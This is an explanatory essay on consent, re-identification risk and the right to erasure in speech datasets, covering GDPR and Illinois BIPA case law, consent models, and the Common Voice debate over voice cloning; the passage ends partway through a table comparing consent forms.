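# Informed consent, re-identification risk and the right to erasure in speech datasets

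## From a personal recording to a trained model

A speech corpus is a collection of recordings, usually with transcripts and some facts about the speakers, assembled for research or for training software. Much of that software does automatic speech recognition (ASR), which turns recorded speech into text. The same recordings can also help software recognise speakers, clean up noisy audio or produce artificial speech. ASR needs many hours of speech from many people, so companies and universities either ask the public for recordings or take existing ones.

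Informed consent concerns what a speaker agreed to and how well they understood it. Re-identification means linking a recording released without a name to the person who spoke. The right to erasure, in Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), lets a person require an organisation to delete data about them, with exceptions. All three become harder to handle as a recording changes hands and form. It starts as a sound file on a phone and ends as a very small influence on the numbers inside a model.

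Speakers often don't know that their recordings have become part of a dataset. *Right the docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023) compared the documentation of nine voice datasets, four of which reuse recordings made for other purposes. LibriSpeech, a widely used ASR corpus, comes from a volunteer audiobook project whose readers had agreed to record audiobooks but not to join a dataset. VoxCeleb, a corpus for identifying speakers, uses clips taken from YouTube without the speakers' consent. TED-LIUM consists of TED talks, and it is unknown whether the speakers consented. LJSpeech, a speech synthesis dataset, uses one audiobook reader's voice and includes no statement about consent.

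### One recording and its holders

Suppose Ana, who lives in the European Union, gives 40 minutes of old voice messages to an open corpus of 1,000 speakers. The messages make up 240 ten-second clips, and her brother is audible in some of them. If the other speakers each gave as much, the corpus contains about 670 hours of speech, a thousandth of it from Ana. Two years later, she asks for her recordings to be deleted. By then, people have downloaded the corpus thousands of times and two organisations have trained models on it.

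| Stage | Who holds what | What someone could still delete |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | Ana has the original; the friend who received the message has a copy; the messaging service may have another | Ana's own copy, and sometimes the friend's, through the app |
| Upload | The corpus's maintainers have the files, Ana's email address and a record of her consent | Everything the maintainers hold, including backups |
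| Corpus | The maintainers have clips, transcripts, metadata such as age band and accent, and a separate file linking speaker numbers to accounts | All her clips, as long as the linking file exists |
| Public release | Every downloader has a complete copy | Her clips in the maintainers' copy and in future versions; earlier downloads stay where they are |
| Copies on other hosts | Mirror sites and merged datasets have her clips, perhaps under new file names | Whatever each host removes, if anybody can find the host |
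| Training | Two organisations have the audio, measurements computed from it, and a model | The audio and the measurements; her effect on the model is a different matter |
| Fine-tuned offspring | Other developers have altered versions of those models, and may never have had the audio | A whole model, since there is no file of Ana's to remove |
| Deployed product | A company runs one of the models on its servers or on customers' devices | The company can replace the model; a device that never updates keeps the old one |

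The linking file in the third row records that speaker 417 is Ana, so anyone who steals it can put names to voices. The maintainers also use it to find her 240 clips when she writes to them. If they destroy it to protect the speakers, Ana may have to send a new sample of her voice, or quote something she said, before anyone can find the clips she wants deleted.

Merging datasets makes the search harder. *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (Papakyriakopoulos, Bourke et al., 2023) reviews 220 speech datasets and describes combining speech from different domains, languages and styles as a standard technique. A developer who trains on such a mixture may know its name but nothing about Ana's corpus or Ana herself.

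### What the software does with the clips

A training example for ASR is a clip and its transcript. The software cuts the sound into slices a few hundredths of a second long and measures how much energy each slice has at each frequency. A neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, uses these measurements to assign probabilities to possible texts. Training compares the result with the transcript and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct text more probable, then moves on to the next clips. The finished model contains parameters shaped by all the clips, including Ana's, but does not store the clips as sound files.

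Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised set of recordings, such as medical dictation. The new model starts from parameters that Ana's clips helped to set, so the clips also influence models built by developers who have never handled her recordings.

Developers judge the result mainly by word error rate (WER):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system replaced with a wrong one, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words actually spoken. Suppose Ana says "tell him I'll be there at six" and the system writes "tell Jim I'll be there six". It replaced one word and left out another, out of seven spoken, so the WER is about 29%. A lower WER is better. Because added words also count as errors, a very bad transcript can score above 100%.

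One reason a developer would want voice messages is to lower a model's WER on everyday speech. People reading aloud tend to be tense and formal and to control their articulation, as Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues note, so a model trained only on read speech is poorly prepared for everyday speech. Voice messages like Ana's capture ordinary talk, which makes them useful for training but also riskier for her to publish, because they are full of names, appointments, quarrels and other people, unlike the prompts on a recording website.

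Speech synthesis turns text into speech, the reverse of recognition, and developers can train it on the same pairs of clip and transcript. Voice cloning is synthesis that sounds like a particular person. Nothing in a sound file limits its use to recognition, so the clips Ana contributed to help with dictation software could technically be used to imitate her.

A speaker embedding is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that a network computes from a stretch of speech. Developers train the network so that the lists from two clips of Ana are closer together than the lists from a clip of Ana and a clip of a stranger. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists *a* and *b*, that is *a·b* / (‖*a*‖‖*b*‖), which approaches 1 as their directions align. An embedding is useful for identifying who spoke, but it can't replace the recording for finding out what they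 said. Corpus maintainers can have innocent reasons to compute embeddings, such as checking that one account belongs to one speaker, but most of the legal problems discussed below start with this kind of computation.

### Personal data, with and without the name

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". Under Recital 26, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation holding the data or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, directly or indirectly. This assessment takes into account cost, time and available technology. The United Kingdom kept these definitions in its own version of the law, the UK GDPR.

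Ana's clips are plainly personal data for the maintainers, who have the linking file. Replacing her name with "speaker 417" pseudonymises the clips, because information kept separately can still identify her. Data are anonymised only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used, and the GDPR does not apply to such data. Dataset descriptions often say "anonymised" when they mean that the names have been removed. The difference is large for voice messages, which still contain Ana's voice and her remarks about her street and her employer.

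The law has shifted on whether pseudonymised data are personal data for everyone who holds them. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), which concerned comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors that an EU authority had passed to a consultancy with codes in place of names. The court held that such data can be personal for the sender, who has the key, without necessarily being personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the individuals. Two months later, in its Digital Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to Article 4(1) of the GDPR. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Revisions to GDPR and Other Digital Rules*, information would fall outside the GDPR for an organisation if identification were legally prohibited or took disproportionate effort.

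That would matter a lot to people who download speech corpora. A company with Ana's clips and no linking file could argue that she is not identifiable *to it*, particularly if the law or its contract forbade it to look for one. The EU's data protection authorities objected strongly. According to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*, they warned that companies would structure themselves to fall outside the law. In October 2026 the member states' governments largely agreed with the authorities. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council of the EU agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. The Council must still negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing text still applies.

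Even under the court's approach, the argument that a recipient can't identify the person is weaker for voices than for written comments. Replacing a name with a code can hide who wrote a comment, but someone who downloads Ana's clips could compare her voice with a video she has posted under her own name.

### When a voice becomes biometric data

A voice recording is personal data, but not automatically biometric data. Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data result from "specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. A stored sound file does not meet that definition, but an embedding precise enough to identify the speaker probably does.

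Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A laboratory therefore needs an exception if it computes Ana's embedding to find her in other recordings. If it computes the same embedding to give a synthetic voice her timbre, it can reasonably argue that it doesn't need one, although it still needs a legal basis for using personal data. Article 9 also covers health data, which the clip contains if Ana tells a friend about her biopsy. The sound of her voice alone may also count as health data, since researchers have used speech models to detect conditions such as Alzheimer's disease and dysarthria, a disorder of articulation.

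The best-known American rule is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. It lists "voiceprint" as a biometric identifier, along with fingerprints and scans of the iris, retina, hand and face, but does not define the term. A private entity that possesses such identifiers must publish a policy on how long it keeps them and when it destroys them. It must destroy them once the original purpose has been met or within three years of the person's last interaction with the entity, whichever comes first. Before collecting a voiceprint, the entity must tell the person in writing that it is collecting it, why, and for how long, and must obtain a written release. Since 2024, an electronic signature has been enough for that release. Individuals can sue over violations. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* gives the damages as $1,000 for a negligent violation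 and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, which add up quickly in a class action.

US health privacy law has a narrower rule. Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), a hospital can treat records as de-identified if it removes eighteen kinds of identifier and has no actual knowledge that the remainder could identify the patient. The list includes "biometric identifiers, including finger and voice prints". The rule does not define a voice print either, so it is arguable whether an untouched recording is one. The list also has a catch-all entry for other unique identifying characteristics, which gives a cautious hospital reason to treat the recording as an identifier. HIPAA binds health care providers, insurers and those who process data for them, so it would cover a clinic that released recordings of its patients but not Ana uploading her own messages.

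### Where a recording ends and a voiceprint begins

Courts have been reading "voiceprint" to cover more than a stored template with a name on it, but less than every recording. If every recording counted, every website that collects speech from people in Illinois would need a written release and a destruction schedule, and a permanent open corpus could hardly exist there. Almost no speech corpus would be affected if only named templates counted.

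Kaamel's *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, a compliance firm's analysis, recounts the 2022 ruling in *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation*, a case about a voice assistant at drive-through restaurants. McDonald's argued that its software only worked out what customers were ordering. The judge said that features such as pitch, volume and accent do not individually identify anyone, but let the claim continue because the customer who sued had also alleged that the system mechanically measured voices and used the measurements to recognise repeat customers. On this reasoning, ordinary speech recognition does not amount to voiceprint collection merely because it analyses sound.

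The more important case for people like Ana concerns voice messages. In August 2023 Natalie Delgado, an Illinois user of Facebook and Messenger, sued Meta, alleging in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms* that it had obtained users' voiceprints without the consent that BIPA requires. Meta answered that it had collected recordings, and that a voiceprint was "something more". In early 2024 Judge Susan Illston let the central claims go ahead. As Courthouse News reported, she held that Delgado did not have to allege that Meta had used her voice to identify her, only that collecting it had made Meta capable of doing so.

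MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026) reports that Meta lost again after the exchange of evidence, when Illston denied it summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. She ruled in May 2026, and the decision became public on 25 June. The issue was still whether Meta could identify people from their recordings, and the ruling, as quoted by Barnes & Thornburg, says "BIPA applies if it could". The judge also rejected the argument that a voiceprint requires enrolment, where a user formally submits a voice sample under their name, but she declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

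How far the ruling reaches depends on what made Meta capable of identifying speakers. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm advising employers, stresses the links between recordings and accounts and Meta's systems for probabilistic matching, and warns that tying a recording to an identity by such means may be enough. Read literally, that would cover many upload forms with a login. Kaamel put more weight on evidence that Meta's systems could process vocal features as well as connect recordings to accounts. Kaamel's reading seems closer to the word "voiceprint", which is hard to apply to a recording that nobody has measured. The ruling doesn't settle this point or establish that Meta took anyone's voiceprint, only that the evidence was good enough for a trial.

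The capability test can also defeat a claim, as it did in the case it comes from, *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms*, decided in 2024 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. The court found that the numerical "face signatures" Facebook computed from such pictures could not identify non-users, so BIPA did not protect those signatures. A claim by Ana's brother, who is audible in a corpus he never joined, might fail for the same reason.

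Meta then asked for permission to appeal immediately. Illston refused in July 2026, holding that *Zellmer* already supplied the legal standard, as MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports. In September a federal judge dismissed a different voiceprint suit against Meta, brought by a Californian who relied on an anti-hacking law. Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that the judge dismissed it because the plaintiff had agreed to Meta's use of his personal data when he opened his account. Kimery's *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized* (2026) notes that the Delgado case was still continuing. General sign-up terms were enough to defeat the claim of unauthorised access, but BIPA requires a specific notice about biometric data that states a purpose and a duration.

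Suppose Ana lived in Chicago and a private company maintained the corpus. If the company only stored and transcribed her clips, it would probably fall outside BIPA, on the reasoning in *Carpenter*. If it also computed an embedding for each account to catch duplicate speakers, and kept the linking file, it would have both a measurement of each voice and the speaker's name. Its lawyers could still argue under the GDPR that checking for duplicates doesn't count as identifying anyone, but that argument about purpose would help them much less in Illinois after *Delgado*.

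## When consent covers a later use

Ana uploads her voice messages to a speech dataset and ticks a box allowing their use to improve speech recognition. Two years later, a game studio downloads the dataset to build talking characters. Whether the studio can lawfully use her recordings depends on what the law accepts as consent and whether it requires consent for this use at all.

### What counts as consent

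Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Freely given means Ana could have refused without suffering for it. Specific means she agreed to stated purposes. To be informed, she must know at least who is responsible for the data and what they want it for. Unambiguous consent takes a statement or a clear action, so silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Under Article 7, the maintainers must be able to prove that she agreed, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

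In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* as a draft for public consultation. The EDPB advises organisations that have power over the people they ask, such as pupils or convicted persons, not to rely on consent if they doubt that it is free. Payment that replaces lost earnings is normally harmless, but payment that makes up a significant part of someone's regular income is more likely to affect their choice. This could apply to crowd workers who make their living recording sentences.

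Consent must also be explicit for the special categories of data in Article 9, such as health data, so Ana would have to agree expressly to the use of that kind of data. Ticking a general box labelled "I donate my clips" is poor evidence that she agreed to have her remarks about a biopsy published, and even weaker evidence that she agreed to let someone compute an embedding to recognise her elsewhere.

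### Licences, ethics forms and other legal bases

A copyright licence is separate from a speaker's consent. With a CC0 waiver, the rights holder gives up their rights in a recording as far as the law allows. Under CC BY 4.0, anyone may copy and adapt the recording if they credit its source. The rights holder may be a company rather than the speaker. A speaker can withdraw consent at any time, but a licensor can't revoke a CC BY licence for people who comply with it. LibriSpeech's readers, for instance, had put their audiobooks in the public domain, which settled the copyright but didn't mean they had consented to being in a dataset.

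Universities often need a participant's consent for ethical reasons before recording them. The EDPB distinguishes this consent to take part in research, which protects a person's dignity and integrity, from consent to the use of personal data. Consent to take part doesn't always meet the GDPR's conditions for consent to data use. One form can ask for both if the speaker can clearly tell the requests apart, though complex or sensitive projects may need separate forms. An ethics board's approval of a study is neither kind of consent, because it doesn't come from the speaker.

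Consent is only one of six legal bases in Article 6. An organisation can instead rely on a task in the public interest, if EU or national law provides for that task, or on legitimate interests. To rely on legitimate interests, it must show that it needs the data for a legitimate aim and that the speaker's interests don't outweigh that aim. The board accepts that scientific research can be a legitimate interest even when a company does it for profit. An organisation using either basis doesn't need Ana's consent, although she has a right to object.

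### Four ways of asking

| Type of consent | What Ana agrees to | What the maintainers do about a new use |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One described project, such as a dictation system for her language | Ask her again or turn the project down |
| Broad | An area of research, such as speech recognition for regional accents | Check that the project belongs to the area and that she would expect it |
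| Tiered | The boxes she ticks, for example recognition but not synthesis | Include her clips only in the uses she ticked |
| Dynamic | The first project now, and each later one when it comes up | Send her a request and leave her clips out until she says yes |

Broad consent rests on Recital 33 of the GDPR, which recognizes that researchers often can't fully identify their purposes when they collect data. The recital also supports tiered consent, since people should be able to agree to only some areas of research or parts of a project. The EDPB reads the recital narrowly and considers "scientific research" too vague a purpose by itself, but cancer research or criminology specific enough. For a speech corpus, "research on automatic speech recognition" would probably be specific enough, while "research and innovation" probably wouldn't.

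Researchers who use broad consent must also make up for its vagueness. The board expects them to publish details of each project as it begins, and suggests further safeguards such as an independent committee or consent that expires. In one of its examples, a network of university hospitals collects patients' data under broad consent for five years, then must ask again before collecting more. If a project falls outside the agreed area, or outside what people would reasonably expect, the researchers should ask for consent to that project.

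Dynamic consent gives Ana the most control, but only while the maintainers keep her email address and the linking file. It doesn't work for copies that others have already downloaded. Tiered consent works a little better for those copies, because the maintainers can publish separate subsets for recognition and synthesis, although a downloader could still ignore the label.

The United Kingdom has put broad consent into the law itself. Since 5 February 2026, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, consent to an area of scientific research is valid on four conditions:

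- its only defect under the ordinary definition is that it covers an area of research;
- the organisation can't yet fully identify its purposes;
- asking in this way fits the recognised ethical standards of the field;
- people can agree to just part of the research, as far as the purposes allow.

The Act counts research as scientific if it "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether or not it is commercial, and includes technological development. Work on a new speech recogniser would plausibly qualify. The European board's draft is more demanding and lists six factors, including independent researchers and results that others can verify. A company that trains a dictation product and publishes nothing would have difficulty meeting several of them.

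British law, however, is stricter than EU law about changing the purpose afterwards. In the EU, further use for scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose, although it still needs a legal basis. A British organisation that collected recordings on the basis of consent generally needs fresh consent for a new purpose, even if that purpose is research. As worded, this restriction applies to the organisation that relied on consent, and it doesn't obviously extend to a company that downloads the published corpus on another legal basis.

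The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses the term "broad consent" in its summary for organisations, *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*. The ICO (2026) consulted on more detailed research guidance between February and May. That guidance was still a draft in late July, when the law firm Stephenson Harwood discussed it in *Are we moving towards a more permissive UK framework* (2026).

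### Can a speaker consent to every use?

There is a short argument that no speaker can validly consent to an open release:

1. Consent covers only purposes that the speaker could understand when giving it.
2. An open licence permits any purpose, including ones that nobody has thought of yet.
3. So consent cannot support a release under an open licence.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that consent to a release must cover everything people may later do with the recordings, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

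A defender of open corpora can argue that a speaker knows roughly what it means to put a recording where anyone can take it, even if she can't list the uses. People who publish poems can't list all the uses of their work either. But the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) rules out consent without any specified purpose, and if "scientific research" is too vague a purpose, then so is "any use".

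I think the answer depends on whose use is in question, because the maintainers and the studio do different things.

The maintainers can plainly state their purpose in publishing speech data, which is to let others use it. The studio's later use is its own processing and needs its own legal basis. Under the board's 2020 guidelines on consent, organisations that want to rely on consent collected by someone else should have been named to the speaker, and nobody can name the future downloaders of an open corpus. The 2026 draft is looser for research, where several organisations can share one broad consent. Ana's consent may therefore well cover the publication, provided the maintainers told her realistically what could follow, without giving the studio a legal basis for its own use.

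The second premise holds for copyright but not for data protection law. A licence can only permit what the licensor has the power to permit, and downloaders who are subject to the GDPR must still comply with it, whatever the licence allows. In practice, this offers little protection if downloaders assume the licence gives them complete permission.

Maintainers could get around the premise with broad consent, by asking Ana to agree to speech recognition research and giving access only to researchers in that field. The board describes research databases that work this way, with conditions on the project and on the researchers' qualifications. But a corpus with such conditions has gated access, so the argument still holds for open releases.

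### Doing without consent

An open release may not need consent, because maintainers and the people who download the corpus could rely on legitimate interests or a public task instead. But an organisation relying on legitimate interests must consider what speakers reasonably expect, and someone who donated clips for dictation software is unlikely to expect a copy of her voice in a game. Under the board's 2020 guidelines, an organisation that asked for consent also cannot switch to legitimate interests if the consent turns out to be defective.

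Legitimate interests also do not lift the ban on using special categories of data. One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which the EDPB says requires that the person intended, by a clear action, to make those particular data accessible to everyone. Ana's upload might meet that test for her remark about the biopsy. The exception is much harder to apply to an embedding that someone computes later, because she never published one.

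Relying on legitimate interests may become easier in the EU. The Commission's Digital Omnibus included a new Article 88c, which would let organisations rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The member states opposed it in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) reported that similar wording was back in the member states' compromise text by 21 May. On 21 October, the Council adopted a version of it, numbered 88bis, as its negotiating position.

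Critics and more neutral observers disagree about how much this would change. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many AI developers already rely on legitimate interests, though the legal ground for this is disputed, and that interests would still have to be weighed. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the safeguards in the text merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen's reading better fits the article's reference to the ordinary legitimate-interests rule. But noyb has a point about the safeguards, because the right to object is of little use to Ana if she doesn't know who is training on her voice.

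Cornelißen describes a narrower exception for special categories of data, which may be present in training material only incidentally. A developer who finds such data must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the system's outputs and away from third parties. Stray remarks about health in voice messages might fit this exception, but a corpus that deliberately collects patients' speech would not.

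None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October.

### The VibraVox form

VibraVox is a speech corpus from the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers (Cnam), a public higher-education institution in Paris. Cnam's *Consent form* gives the purpose as research into noise-resilient microphones for one doctoral thesis. If the form had no further terms, this would be a clear case of narrow consent followed by an unlimited release.

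Cnam tells speakers that it will publish the recordings under CC BY 4.0, and explains that this "allows anyone to share and adapt your data". The speakers therefore agreed to open reuse, in words that most people can follow. But Cnam didn't indicate what "anyone" might do with the recordings, such as train a speaker recognition system or clone a voice.

Other parts of the form make the agreement harder to interpret. It lists the doctoral researcher and his supervisor as the recipients of the data, which is hard to reconcile with a public download. It describes the published recordings as anonymised, yet gives speakers the right to delete them as personal data, a right they wouldn't have if the recordings were anonymous. Cnam may keep the data for up to 50 years. It advises anyone who wants erasure to ask before publication, which was then planned for 1 October 2023.

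The VibraVox consent form is good evidence of consent to the microphone research and weaker but still reasonable evidence of consent to publication. A company that wants to train a voice-cloning system on VibraVox would need its own legal basis. Cnam might have had an alternative to consent, since the EDPB lists a provision of the French Research Code among the national laws meant to support research in the public interest.

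### Common Voice and voice cloning

Mozilla's Common Voice is a much larger test. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction*, it has over a million contributors and 36,000 hours of speech in 300 languages, all released under CC0. Volunteers joined with speech recognition in mind. In 2023 one of them, with the username bozden, opened a thread about text-to-speech (TTS) on the project's forum, titled *Explicitly forbidding/limiting TTS usage?*

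In *Right the docs*, co-author Kathy Reid explained that a good synthetic voice used to require many hours of clean recordings from one speaker, which Common Voice didn't offer. Newer systems such as Microsoft's VALL-E, trained on 60,000 hours of other people's speech, could imitate an unfamiliar speaker from a few seconds of audio. Free software and online platforms had also made such models easier to build. People could now use the existing clips to clone voices, which contributors had not considered.

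This was personal for bozden, who had persuaded hundreds of people to contribute and assured them that the coded speaker numbers kept them unidentifiable. When supporting CC0, bozden had thought that voices would become only "small bumps in a model's parameters". Now hours of usable recordings of relatives and friends, mostly women, were online, and bozden feared that their voices would end up in sex bots and animated pornography. bozden wanted Mozilla to warn contributors about misuse and forbid cloning of individual voices. Mozilla's staff closed the original request, saying that nobody can add restrictions to a Creative Commons licence, and moved the question to the forum.

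Another user, cjbaker, defended the open donation and thought many contributors wanted to give their voices to the public domain, much like LibriVox's readers. Synthesis also has uses besides impersonation. It lets blind people use computers, and for several languages Common Voice may be the only material available for building a synthetic voice. A developer can blend many speakers into a voice that resembles none of them. bozden accepted that distinction and said the worry was cloning.

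The two sides ended up closer than the thread's title suggests. Reid proposed a data trust, an organisation that would look after the recordings and allow only the uses each contributor had agreed to, with separate permissions for recognition and synthesis. cjbaker also supported individual choice, if contributors really wanted to move away from the public domain. This approach, called tiered consent, would have suited both the volunteer who wants a synthetic voice for a small language and the one who fears having their voice cloned. Reid admitted that it would be cumbersome with tens of thousands of existing contributors, and did not settle how it would be enforced.

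The episode supports the first premise of the argument against open releases. Contributors could understand that strangers would use their clips, but those who joined before 2023 had little reason to expect cloning from a few seconds of amateur audio. Their agreement to CC0 is still evidence that they accepted publication, but it is poor evidence that they accepted having their voices cloned. A maintainer who told new contributors only about speech recognition today would have less excuse for not mentioning cloning.

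Mozilla has since built a separate platform, the Mozilla Data Collective, where dataset owners choose the licence and decide who can access the data. Common Voice remains under CC0, according to the Open Source Initiative page. The new platform gives communities more control than a public-domain release does, but the owner who sets the terms may not be the person speaking in the dataset.

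## What a consent form should say about speech recognition uses

Early Common Voice contributors had little reason to expect voice cloning, but anyone writing a consent form today knows about it and can address it. The need to explain "speech recognition" is less obvious, but the phrase covers several things developers do with recordings, and a speaker could reasonably agree to some and refuse others.

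| Use | What developers do | Why Ana might care |
|---|---|---|
| Training a recogniser | Adjust a model until it transcribes her clips correctly | Her speech has a lasting influence on the model |
| Testing a recogniser | Compare a finished model's transcripts of her clips with the correct ones | The model learns nothing from her |
| Fine-tuning for a group | Adapt a finished model to people with her accent or illness | People like her benefit, but her clips carry a label for the group |
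| Pre-training a speech encoder | Train a network on general patterns in speech, often without transcripts | Other developers can adapt the network to different tasks |
| Commercial deployment | Put the model into a product | A company makes money from something she gave for free |
| Transcription for surveillance | Run the finished model on other people's calls or chats | She may have helped to monitor people who never agreed to it |

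Testing is the most limited use Ana can agree to. If she changes her mind, the developer drops her clips from the next test and doesn't have to change any trained model. A cautious speaker could allow only testing.

Fine-tuning a model to recognize a particular group's speech can be a strong reason to contribute recordings. The Speech Accessibility Project, led by the University of Illinois and supported by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, collects recordings from people whose disabilities make their speech hard for software to recognize. In *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility*, Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a general speech model on 151 hours of recordings from 190 participants with Parkinson's disease. On new sentences from 42 other people with the disease, the fine-tuned model had a word error rate (WER) of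 23.7%, compared with 36.3% for the same general model fine-tuned on 960 hours of audiobooks instead.

Commercial use may put some speakers off, but it is often how a better recogniser reaches the people who need it. According to the Speech Accessibility Project, Microsoft announced accuracy gains of 18% to 60% using the project's data. Permission can also cover some uses and not others. The Open Source Initiative's *New licensing initiatives for AI training data* describes the Montreal License, which separates benchmarking, research and internal use from selling a model or its output.

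Surveillance is the use people are least likely to think of when they read "speech recognition". Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues mention software that monitors prisoners' phone calls. The transcripts are probably less accurate for Black prisoners and can lead to unequal treatment. Ana's clips could improve such software even if nobody monitored her. Under Unity's *Safe Voice Consent*, video game players who want voice chat agree in one step to moderators monitoring their speech and to Unity training moderation models on it. A player who accepts the monitoring but not the training can refuse only by turning voice chat off.

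### Uses that need a separate answer

Voice cloning, speaker recognition and guessing personal traits are different tasks from transcription, and agreement to one says little about the others.

Companies that make synthetic voices sometimes ask for very specific consent. Microsoft requires a recording in which the speaker gives their name and acknowledges that a named company will create a synthetic version of their voice. It also uses this recording to check that the speaker is the person in the training data. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a system that generates a new sentence naming the model for each session, so that nobody can reuse an old recording as permission. The maintainers of a public corpus can't be so specific because they don't know who will download it, which is a good reason to exclude cloning from the permitted uses of a recognition corpus.

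Even if a consent form excludes voice cloning from the permitted uses, someone could still clone a participant's voice, so the form should mention that risk. Before recording for *Timers and Such* (2021), a corpus of spoken commands involving numbers, participants read a one-sentence warning that someone could use their samples to imitate them.

A consent form should let volunteers decide on speaker recognition separately because its purpose is to identify people. *Benchmark Dataset Dynamics, Bias and Privacy Challenges in Voice Biometrics Research* (2023) emphasises the field's military and security origins and its wide use in surveillance. For that reason, it questions whether the research exemption that the University of Oxford invokes for VoxCeleb should apply to this kind of data. A volunteer told only that her clips are for "speech research" won't connect them with identification, surveillance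 or the military.

For health-related speech, *Promoting the Responsible Development of Speech Datasets* (2024) recommends telling participants what someone might infer from their recordings and who will receive the results. Developers could try the same inferences on Ana's corpus, although it isn't medical. Inferences about emotion and origin are harder to separate from speech recognition. Maintainers need to know Ana's accent to check whether a recogniser works equally well for everyone, but the same label could train software that guesses where a stranger comes from.

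No list of excluded uses will be complete. *Can We Share Speech Data With Differential Privacy?* (November 2026) describes a method that disguises speakers with the real voices of people in a public corpus. The method gives these "donors" no privacy protection and puts other people's words in their voices. A ban on "voice cloning for impersonation" might not cover this use, since its aim is to protect the disguised speaker. A ban on making speech that sounds like the contributor would cover both this use and the game studio's characters. Exclusions that describe the result for the contributor will probably stay useful longer than those that name a technology.

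### Why "ASR only" is hard to keep

Many recognisers have two parts. An encoder, *f*, turns a clip *x* into a sequence of number lists, each describing a short stretch of sound. A much smaller output layer, *g*, turns those lists into text:

text = *g*(*f*(*x*))

Developers can pre-train the encoder on recordings without transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0, the general model in the Parkinson's experiment, they hide parts of the audio and train the network to pick the right description of each hidden part from several candidates. They then add the output layer and train on transcribed clips. This saves a great deal of work because one encoder can serve many recognisers. CLEAR Global, a non-profit working on language technology for marginalised languages, has published a series of Hausa recognisers based on a single encoder.

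Another developer can keep *f* and replace *g* with a different output layer, *h*:

diagnosis = *h*(*f*(*x*))

The new layer might distinguish healthy speech from dysarthria, or one speaker from another. This requires information about the voice as well as the words, and the encoder's number lists often contain both. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues note that researchers have used ASR models to detect obstructive sleep apnoea. A developer needs recordings of patients to build such a detector, but not the recordings used to train the encoder.

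"ASR only" can therefore mean promises of very different strength. The maintainers can forbid downloaders to examine Ana's clips for signs of illness. They could also forbid pre-training, but this would exclude a common way of building recognisers, and developers could still reuse the inner layers of an ordinary recogniser. The maintainers can't realistically promise that nobody will ever adapt a published model that learned from her clips.

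These promises also protect different interests. Someone who runs a dementia detector on Ana's voice messages may learn something about her. Her privacy isn't harmed if someone builds a detector on an encoder she helped train and uses it on other people, because they learn nothing about her. She may still object to having helped, and a consent form should tell her this could happen.

Some projects describe the purpose differently to speakers and developers. Participants in *Timers and Such* read about voice technology and open source voice interfaces, but the dataset's documentation lists "representation learning for audio and language", which includes training encoders, among the intended uses. A statement of intended use also doesn't restrict anyone by itself. Common Voice (2025) describes its Hausa recordings as intended mainly for training and evaluating ASR, but releases them under CC0,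 which permits many other uses.

### Four projects compared

Kyutai, a non-profit AI laboratory in Paris, collects voices for synthesis and for an open dataset. Its *Unmute Voice Donation Project Terms of Use* (2025) and *Unmute Voice Donation Project Privacy Policy* are useful here for how they handle public release. TWB Voice is CLEAR Global's recording platform. Its handbook outlines the consent form in *7.3 Informed consent* and the conditions for downloaders in *7.2 Legal issues*. The University of Edinburgh's *Participant Information Sheet* is for students who record a few sentences for their own ASR course. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues summarise the Speech Accessibility Project's consent form, and the project's *FAQ on using our data* covers what recipients must sign.

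| Clause | Kyutai | CLEAR Global (TWB Voice) | University of Edinburgh | Speech Accessibility Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | An open voice dataset; Kyutai's own text-to-speech models | Training ASR models | Lab and assignment work in one course | Better ASR for people with impaired speech |
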